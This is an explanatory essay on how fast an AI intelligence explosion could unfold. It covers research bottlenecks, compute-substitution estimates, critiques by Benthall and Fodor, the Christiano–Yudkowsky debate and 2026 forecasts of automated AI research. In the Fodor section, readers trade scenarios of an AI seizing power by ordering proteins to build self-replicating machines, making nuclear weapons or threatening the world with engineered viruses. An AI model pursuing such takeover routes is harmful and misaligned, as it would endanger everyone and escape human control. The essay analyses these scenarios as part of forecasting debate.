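The last step matters so much because AI's skills are uneven. AI Impacts gives the example of a car that notices bicycles far better than people do before it can drive safely. In research, an AI that does nine-tenths of the work at 100 times human speed is idle most of the time while people do the rest.

Amdahl's law already allows for AI that helps people before it can replace them. Research therefore speeds up well before AI replaces people, and its speed doesn't jump straight from 1 to 100. But AI Impacts concedes that people can't benefit from every strength of a machine. For example, a computer's fast reactions don't help a driver who still has to steer.

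The steady path also assumes that as soon as AI can do a task, it does it 100 times as fast as people. If AI at first only matches human speed at the last tenth of the work, and then doubles its speed there every year, research goes 17 times as fast after one year, 29 times after two and 66 times after four. The speed of research then depends largely on that last tenth, so the argument again needs evidence about how fast AI will improve at it.

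Developers are unlikely to leave an obvious bottleneck alone. When AI does 90% of the work, the remaining tenth takes up 92% of the time. Halving that time would make research almost twice as fast, while doubling the AI's speed at everything else would make it only 4% faster. A gain that large attracts effort, as in AI Impacts' example of the gun, so the last tasks may be automated sooner than their difficulty suggests.

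But the last tasks may also be the hardest, since developers automate the easy ones first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. People also still set the priorities for OpenAI's "automated research intern". If such judgments remain hard to automate for long, the slowing path is the better forecast.

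### Weak links in the economy

Developers can also reorganise the work so that they need less of whatever is scarce. Instead of waiting for an expert to choose the best of five designs, they could let AI test all five. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far one input can replace another. It is 0 when inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like jars and lids. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one input can make up for a fixed supply of the other. Below 1, the scarce input limits output, however plentiful the other is. Economists call the tasks that set this limit "weak links".

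Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out the ceiling for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They apply this to all work that someone could do remotely with a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, infinite productivity in that work raises total output by just under 20%. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

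This formula keeps everyone in their old jobs. Tadepalli applies the same kind of model to AI research and lets people move to the tasks that only they can do. Tadepalli's reason for modelling separate tasks is that simpler models let quantity replace quality without limit. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. When people can move, the exponent in the formula becomes 1 / (1 − σ), and the ceiling is much higher. If AI does 90% of the tasks infinitely well, the two versions give these limits:

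| σ | Ceiling if people stay in their old tasks | Ceiling if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 37 | 370 |

Amdahl's law is the case in which σ is 0 and people move to the remaining tasks, so if people still do a tenth of the tasks, research can go at most 10 times as fast. Tadepalli's main estimate uses a σ of 0.61, from Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI. With that value, research could go hundreds of times as fast with the same share of tasks left to people. Those tasks were the only obstacle to an explosion in 7% of Tadepalli's simulations, while slow gains in efficiency were the only obstacle in 37%. But the σ in these estimates comes from other parts of the economy.

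In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already studied how weak links affect research. They found that automating a fixed share of research tasks speeds up progress for a while but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which can sustain exponential growth. Growth can become infinite if AI takes over every task. If σ is exactly 1, even incomplete automation can be enough for this.

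Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times as fast since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They argue that this is because growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If they improve as fast as in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower simulation, nobody could tell from the next 75 years of growth figures whether such tasks exist. The inputs are shaky because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

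Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts largely to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's analysis but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation to come earlier than he allows for. They disagree mostly about when the weak links will be automated.

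Intellectual tasks that only people can do can delay human-level AI, but they can't slow the takeoff that begins when it arrives, because an AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work leaves no such tasks. A bottleneck can slow the takeoff itself only if it involves something that more thinking doesn't supply.

### Computing power and experiments

Computing power is the most obvious possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues list several uses for which it could run short, including testing new algorithms, running the AI researchers and training new models. They add data as another possible bottleneck. If the number of AI researchers grows but computing power doesn't, they may produce ideas faster than anyone can test them.

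In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this bottleneck is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and human or AI researchers. In their model, if the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that the returns ratio r exceeds 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed number of human researchers would keep speeding up. They consider this fairly implausible. If it is exactly 1, the feedback loop is weaker but can still explode. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this case to estimate that r falls to a third when computing power stops growing.

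Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when the relative price of computing power fell by 1%, companies used about 2.58% more of it per researcher. On this evidence, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power.

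Whitfill and Wu's other version of the model counts experiments instead. Frontier models have grown so quickly that an experiment at nearly full size has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. When they took this into account, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If it is 0, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments, and a software-only explosion would be very unlikely.

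So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio that The Information, a news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

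The ceiling on research output also depends on how far the elasticity is below 1. If computing power and researchers count equally in Jones and Tonetti's formula, so that s is one half, infinitely many AI researchers would only double research output at an elasticity of 0.5. They would raise it about 32-fold at 0.83 and about 270-fold at 0.89. Tom Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure of about 30 for the 0.83 case. At 30 times the human pace, ten years of research would take four months. A bottleneck can therefore rule out an unlimited explosion and still allow a moderate takeoff.

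Reaching such a ceiling takes an enormous number of researchers. At an elasticity of 0.83, a thousand times as many researchers produce about ten times as much, and a million times as many produce 24 times as much. Davidson's essay quotes Epoch AI's warning that any software-driven acceleration could last only until computing power became the bottleneck. Epoch AI adds that nobody has a good estimate of when that would happen.

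Those who think the bottleneck is not severe argue that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they can choose ideas more carefully and test them on small models first. If better judgment raises the success rate from one experiment in twenty to one in five, the same computers yield four times as many successes. In this example, better choices can improve results at most twentyfold, since by then every experiment succeeds.

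Smaller experiments could help more. If researchers can predict how an idea will perform at full size from a test one-thousandth as large, they can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To keep easing the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

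The historical evidence is against relying on small tests. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past advances, ran some small tests of its own, and found that developers had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and confirm the most important advances. But those developers were humans whose budgets kept growing, so they had little reason to find methods that needed less computing power. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments to measure the elasticity directly. Until someone does so, limited computing power could plausibly slow the process, but we don't know by how much.

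### Can an AI reason its way to better predictions?

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) argues that an AI can't improve very far by rewriting itself, whatever hardware it runs on. He concentrates on prediction because it is useful for almost any goal, and he reasons that an AI that can't get much better at predicting can't have an intelligence explosion. He describes prediction with Bayes' theorem and identifies four things that could improve an AI's predictions.

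| What the AI could improve | What limits the improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of its calculations | No calculation can be better than perfect |
| Speed | The hardware it runs on |
| Prior beliefs | It has no intelligent way to improve them without data |
| Data | No fixed limit, but it has to get the data from the world |

These limits are real, but they slow a takeoff only if AI gets near them. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most real problems, so AI systems rely on rough approximations and may have a lot of room to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) guesses that software could become about a trillion times as efficient at learning before it reached physical limits. The first factor of 100,000 would bring it level with human learning. The guess is very uncertain, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the gain would be a billionfold.

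DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess through calculation alone. It started with only the rules and became stronger than any person by playing against itself. It didn't have to collect data from the outside world, because the rules contain everything a player needs to know. The same applies to mathematics and parts of programming.

Most questions about the world can't be answered by reasoning alone. A perfect reasoner estimating how often a biased coin lands heads would still typically be off by about 5 percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000. If each toss took a day, the 10,000 tosses would take 27 years. Benthall is right that intelligence can't replace observations of this kind, although it can help choose which ones to make.

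Benthall also argues that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving an AI, might rise with the AI's intelligence because the easiest improvements come first. If recalcitrance and the effort the AI puts in both grow in proportion to its intelligence, it gains about the same amount each year instead of accelerating. That is possible, but the measured returns to AI research are a better guide than an assumed proportion. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive. It is strongest against an isolated AI that improves by thought alone, but AI companies constantly supply their systems with new chips and data.

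### Science, subsystems and factories

Fodor relies on bottlenecks too. Besides the charge of circularity, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* gives five positive arguments against a fast takeoff. Three are about building a superintelligence, and two are about what it could do afterwards.

Fodor's first argument is that science and engineering never move as fast as a takeoff within days would require. This is a good argument against the sudden emergence of superhuman AI, but a weaker one against an explosion that starts from human-level AI, because by then people are no longer the only researchers. Fodor grants that running a simulated human mind faster than real time might change the pace, and a human-level AI that ran faster than a person would have the same effect. AI can also contribute well before it reaches human level. Whitfill and Wu mention a small gain from AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind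 system whose algorithms cut the training time of language models by 1%.

His next argument is about the difficulty of getting many specialised subsystems to work together. Language models have weakened it, because developers train a single network on many kinds of task at once and don't have to connect separate programs for translation, arithmetic and programming. Trial and error still takes time, though. Forethought estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, so ten training runs in sequence would take two and a half years, however fast the AI researchers thought. Developers could shorten this by running trials side by side or by adjusting existing models, which is much faster.

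Parallelisation, the problem Amdahl studied, has been less of an obstacle than Fodor expected. Developers spread the training of one model over many thousands of chips, and copies of a finished model can work on separate problems at the same time. Research is harder to divide, but the exponent λ in the growth equation already accounts for this, so it isn't an additional reason to expect slow progress.

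Fodor's last two arguments are that physical experiments and infrastructure would slow a superintelligence down. To overpower governments, he argues, it would need new technologies and would have to test them on real chemicals, machines and societies, because most simulations would require impossible amounts of computation. It would also need factories, energy, raw materials and legal permits. These take years or decades to put in place, and better machines could speed up construction only after somebody had built them.

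One reader replied with a scenario from Yudkowsky in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receives proteins by post, and within days has tiny machines that build more machines. Fodor answered that a parcel of protein contains very little material and that the AI would soon need its own laboratories. The reader countered that machines that doubled in number every 100 seconds could turn a tiny sample into a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, using uranium from the sea.

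Another reader calculated how much seawater the uranium would require. Seawater contains about 3 micrograms of uranium per litre, and less than 1% of that is the isotope a bomb needs. By those figures, one bomb requires the uranium from nearly 2 cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million bombs require about half the volume of the Mediterranean. (The reader's own answer was ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Fast doubling doesn't remove the need to move that much water. The first reader accepted the point about uranium and suggested that an AI could threaten the world with engineered viruses instead.

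Fodor's conclusion that the need for infrastructure rules out a fast takeoff doesn't follow. Takeoff is a rise in ability, and an AI could become far more capable than people before its first factory was built. The argument does count against a quick rise to world domination, which Bostrom wanted to infer from a fast takeoff.

### From better software to a changed world

Aghion and colleagues make the same separation in their model by giving intellectual and physical tasks different levels of productivity. An AI that improves itself can drive productivity in intellectual tasks towards infinity, but output may still rise only modestly if physical tasks are essential to production. Output explodes only if superintelligence also finds ways to speed up the physical work, and physical limits may prevent this. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the efficiency of power plants no matter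 who designs them.

Some physical work also feeds back into AI, because better and more plentiful chips remove the shortage of computing power. Forethought describes separate feedback loops for software, chip design and chip production, and gives very rough estimates for each:

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate on its own | Possible growth in effective computing power |
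|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip design | Many months, to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

These chances apply once AI has automated the work in that loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots and factories roughly doubles how fast they can build more, while doubling the number of software researchers may not double how fast they produce useful ideas. If software progress stalled for lack of chips, AI could still accelerate later through chip design and production. The long delays would make such a takeoff gradual at first, though Forethought thinks it could eventually become extremely fast.

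Physical bottlenecks can therefore delay the economic effects of a takeoff in software. AI could become vastly better at research within months while the time needed to build factories, run clinical trials and get building permits kept economic growth close to normal. Christiano's test uses world output, so it would not detect the change until later.

Slow economic effects from AI wouldn't necessarily give people more time to prepare for its dangers. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may make some of its risks arrive sooner. Producing something useful requires every essential link to work, while damaging a single link can do great harm. He gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system. Having to build factories would slow an industrial boom far more than it would slow such an attack.

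## What do the two sides predict about takeoff speed?

In his September 2021 comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky also wrote that he mainly expected economic growth to stay near normal, at 5% a year, until AI killed everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would keep earlier AI from having much effect. In his example, scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little until it can bypass the bureaucracy that follows. Christiano expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year.

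These predictions conflict, but nobody can check them until a takeoff is close. Christiano and Yudkowsky, joined by Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, therefore spent part of that autumn looking for disagreements that could be tested sooner.

### Why each thought the other predicted too little

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky expected AI to be unlike almost every earlier technology but made no short-term predictions about how it would differ. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's view was too easy to defend afterwards, because whatever happened, someone could find forerunners and conclude that the takeoff had precedents.

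They tested this on the game of Go. Christiano first guessed that DeepMind's programs had put computer Go five or six years ahead of schedule. He then calculated the lead from rating points. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so Go had made 16 years of progress in about five, a jump of 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and a little more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, but his final guess was still about ten years, which AI Impacts counts as a substantial jump.

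Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the measure in hindsight to make progress look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of the earlier trend was from 2014, before DeepMind's success at Go. He also thought Go was a poor guide to AI as a whole, because few people had invested in Go programs.

One reader objected that this defence depends on where we draw the boundaries of a field. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but a fair number were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small team built transformative AI with a new technique, a defender of Christiano could say afterwards that hardly anyone had been working on that technique. Christiano replied that such upsets account for a small share of technological progress however one measures it. New approaches usually start worse than old ones, and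 in important fields they attract heavy investment before they overtake them.

Yudkowsky doubted that investors have this much foresight. Financial markets have far more participants and lower barriers to entry than AI does, yet they reacted late to Covid and to the mortgage crisis.

The industry has since grown much as Christiano expected. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. By Christiano's reasoning, this investment makes a large jump by a small team less likely than it was in 2021. But Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution doesn't depend on how many people are looking for improvements in AI.

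### From almost no progress to very rapid progress

Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky and Christiano might not disagree much about the technology itself. Yudkowsky had said that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was already rapidly improving itself, or in a couple of years if progress was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano also expected it to take roughly a couple of years. He ruled out two hours because an AI that could make the transition in two years would come before one that could make it in two hours.

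Christiano suggested plotting how long each successive AI would need to make itself superintelligent, and guessed that this time would halve every year. Suppose the first version would need four years. The next year's version would need two years and the one after that would need one, so both would finish in year 3. A version that needed only two hours would arrive after about 14 years, long after an earlier one had finished. If he is right about the halving, the first takeoff to finish lasts a year or two.

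Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that needs two years for the task would arrive before one that needs two hours, but he did not agree that the gap between their arrivals would be more than two years. If the time needed fell from two years to two hours within a month, the faster AI would finish first.

Christiano therefore asked why an AI effort that needed no people would suddenly go from almost no progress to very rapid progress. Developers can measure how well AI does AI research without human help, and he expected it to improve steadily. Yudkowsky answered that early systems are incomplete. He compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". He also pointed to early humans, who at some point began to increase their own food supply instead of living off whatever the savanna provided.

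A reader compared Yudkowsky's AI to a steam locomotive with a part missing. It moves only as fast as people can push it until someone fits the part, and then it accelerates to full speed. Another reader replied that real steam engines developed gradually. The first ones were so inefficient that people used them only as pumps, and it took decades of improvement before an engine could move its own weight.

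AI has become useful for research well before it can do all of it, so AI research now looks more like the history of steam engines than like the broken locomotive. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. GPT-6, a newer model, still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. This evidence doesn't settle how much faster research will go once AI needs no help, which is the question Yudkowsky cares about most.

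In a later discussion, Christiano said he expected software efficiency at this stage to double about every year while people did the work, and about every six months once AI did most of it. After that, each doubling would take less time than the last. If each took half as long as the one before, the rest of the takeoff would last about a year. This "slow" takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

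### A 30% chance and a bet

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, defining it as world output doubling in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. He gave 10% to 20% to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined. The remaining 70% covered both a gradual takeoff and the possibility that growth never explodes. He had intended this definition to describe a change more abrupt than anything in history, but accepted a correction from someone who had found two such accelerations in estimates of output around the time farming began.

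Only one of their disagreements became a clear bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded the probabilities they gave to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. His was 8% and Yudkowsky's was at least 16%. A win would therefore favour Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two, while no win would favour Christiano's by a factor of about 1.1 (92% against 84%).

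In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the IMO. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the company as saying the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. According to a later comment on Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

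Christiano had written that an AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. He added that he would change his mind less if AI won gold only in some years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both conditions held, since AI reached only silver standard in 2024 and the 2025 winners failed to solve the hardest problem.

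The approach to gold was also fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the result revealed little new ability, since Google had announced in May that its Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad. Yudkowsky was closer on how soon AI would reach gold, but progress looked more like what Christiano expects. The bet was weak evidence about takeoff. Christiano had warned beforehand that it hardly tested his claim about crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer.

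Their other predictions are still unresolved. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy and $10 trillion spent on training a single model. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered to bet at 25% that automation would drive economic growth above 10% for four consecutive years before 2045. Christiano acknowledged that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

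### Forecasts made in 2026

The most explicit recent forecast is Chan and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think the evidence, which they call preliminary and mixed, suggests that one is possible.

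They calculate what would happen after AI takes over all AI research. Software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, their estimate of today's pace. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates of returns for three areas of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

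Most of the acceleration comes late. Over the 17 months, efficiency doubles between eight and nine times, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. If r stayed the same, efficiency would become infinite two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen, because r must fall below 1 as AI nears physical limits, but they don't estimate when r will do so. Their calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data.

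The value of λ is questionable too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although the paper itself warns that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. Changing one or two inputs alters the result a great deal:

| Inputs | Time from full automation until progress is ten times as fast as today |
|---|---|
| As published | 17 months |
| λ = 1, same r | 23 months |
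| λ = 0.6, same r | 37 months |
| λ = 1, r = 1.07 (Tadepalli's estimate) | 91 months |
| r = 1 | never |
| As published, but the first doubling takes half as long | 8 months |

The last row matters because the published calculation assumes that full automation brings no immediate speedup. Elsewhere, the paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. An AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher one working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. These figures assume that expert-level AI costs no more to run than present systems.

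Even 2 million researchers would be 400 times a staff of 5,000. With λ at 0.6 and no other bottleneck, research would immediately go about 36 times as fast. But running all those researchers would leave no computing power for their experiments, so research could start at anywhere from close to today's speed to many times faster.

Christiano now thinks a very fast start is possible. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nine years since the transformer appeared. He believes this would produce superintelligence. He calls the evidence "very uncertain" and thinks full automation could take anywhere from several months to several years. With Chan and colleagues' returns, that much algorithmic progress in six months would require research to start about three times as fast as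 they assume.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. He sounds more alarmed in his new statement, but what he describes doesn't require a discontinuity. He still expects an accelerating feedback loop, as he did in 2021, and a six-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition.

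Other forecasters who take an explosion seriously also expect it to take months or years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Compressing twenty years into two would be a tenfold speedup, and compressing them into two months would be a 120-fold speedup. Davidson and Houlden, also writing for Forethought, estimated in 2025 that a software explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, AI advances from outperforming the best programmers to superintelligence within a year.

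Sceptics mostly dispute the returns or expect bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues judged the present loop too weak to sustain an acceleration, and Chan and colleagues agree that it hasn't reached the threshold yet, though they think newer systems are probably close. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, automation adds little to incomes by 2060, but that result is consistent with a much faster rise in AI capabilities.

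### What separates the forecasts

Among those who expect a takeoff lasting months or years, the largest differences come from assumptions about the returns to research and the speed of progress when AI takes over the research. In the table, lowering r from 1.4 to 1.07 with λ at 1 lengthens the time from about two years to more than seven. The stopping point determines how far the explosion goes, but if it is more than eight or nine doublings away, it has less effect on how soon progress becomes ten times as fast.

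Yudkowsky's two-hour case depends almost entirely on starting speed. With Chan and colleagues' returns, all the doublings together take just over four times as long as the first. For them all to finish in two hours, the first would have to take about 28 minutes, which is roughly 7,000 times today's pace. Christiano thinks AI would take over the work when it was only about as fast as the people it replaced, since a faster AI would already have taken over. For Yudkowsky to be right, something has to keep AI from taking over the work until it is much faster than people.

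If AI research sped up sharply over the next few years while the economy grew at its ordinary rate, that would be some evidence against Christiano's 2021 forecast. Yudkowsky would say he had predicted this. Economists who expect weak links to hold AI back would also have predicted ordinary growth, so we can't tell from it whether a takeoff is near or far off.

The two sides would also disagree about how to interpret a new model that suddenly doubled the pace of research. Yudkowsky could take it as a sign that AI had crossed a threshold. Christiano would want to know how much more the developer had spent on it and how well the previous model did. If AI instead did more and more of the research while overall progress stayed steady, the reason could be diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the remaining human work. Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI research has been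 automated.

Christiano suggested in 2021 measuring AI research done without human help, which would separate the two views better. Suppose a company gave each new model the same computing power and a month to improve a training method on its own. If four successive models improved the method's efficiency by 2%, 5%, 12% and 30%, that would be the steady rise Christiano expects, and developers would see full automation coming. If the first three achieved nothing and the fourth achieved 30%, Yudkowsky's picture of a machine with a missing part would look much more plausible. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report similar figures, including the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms improve.
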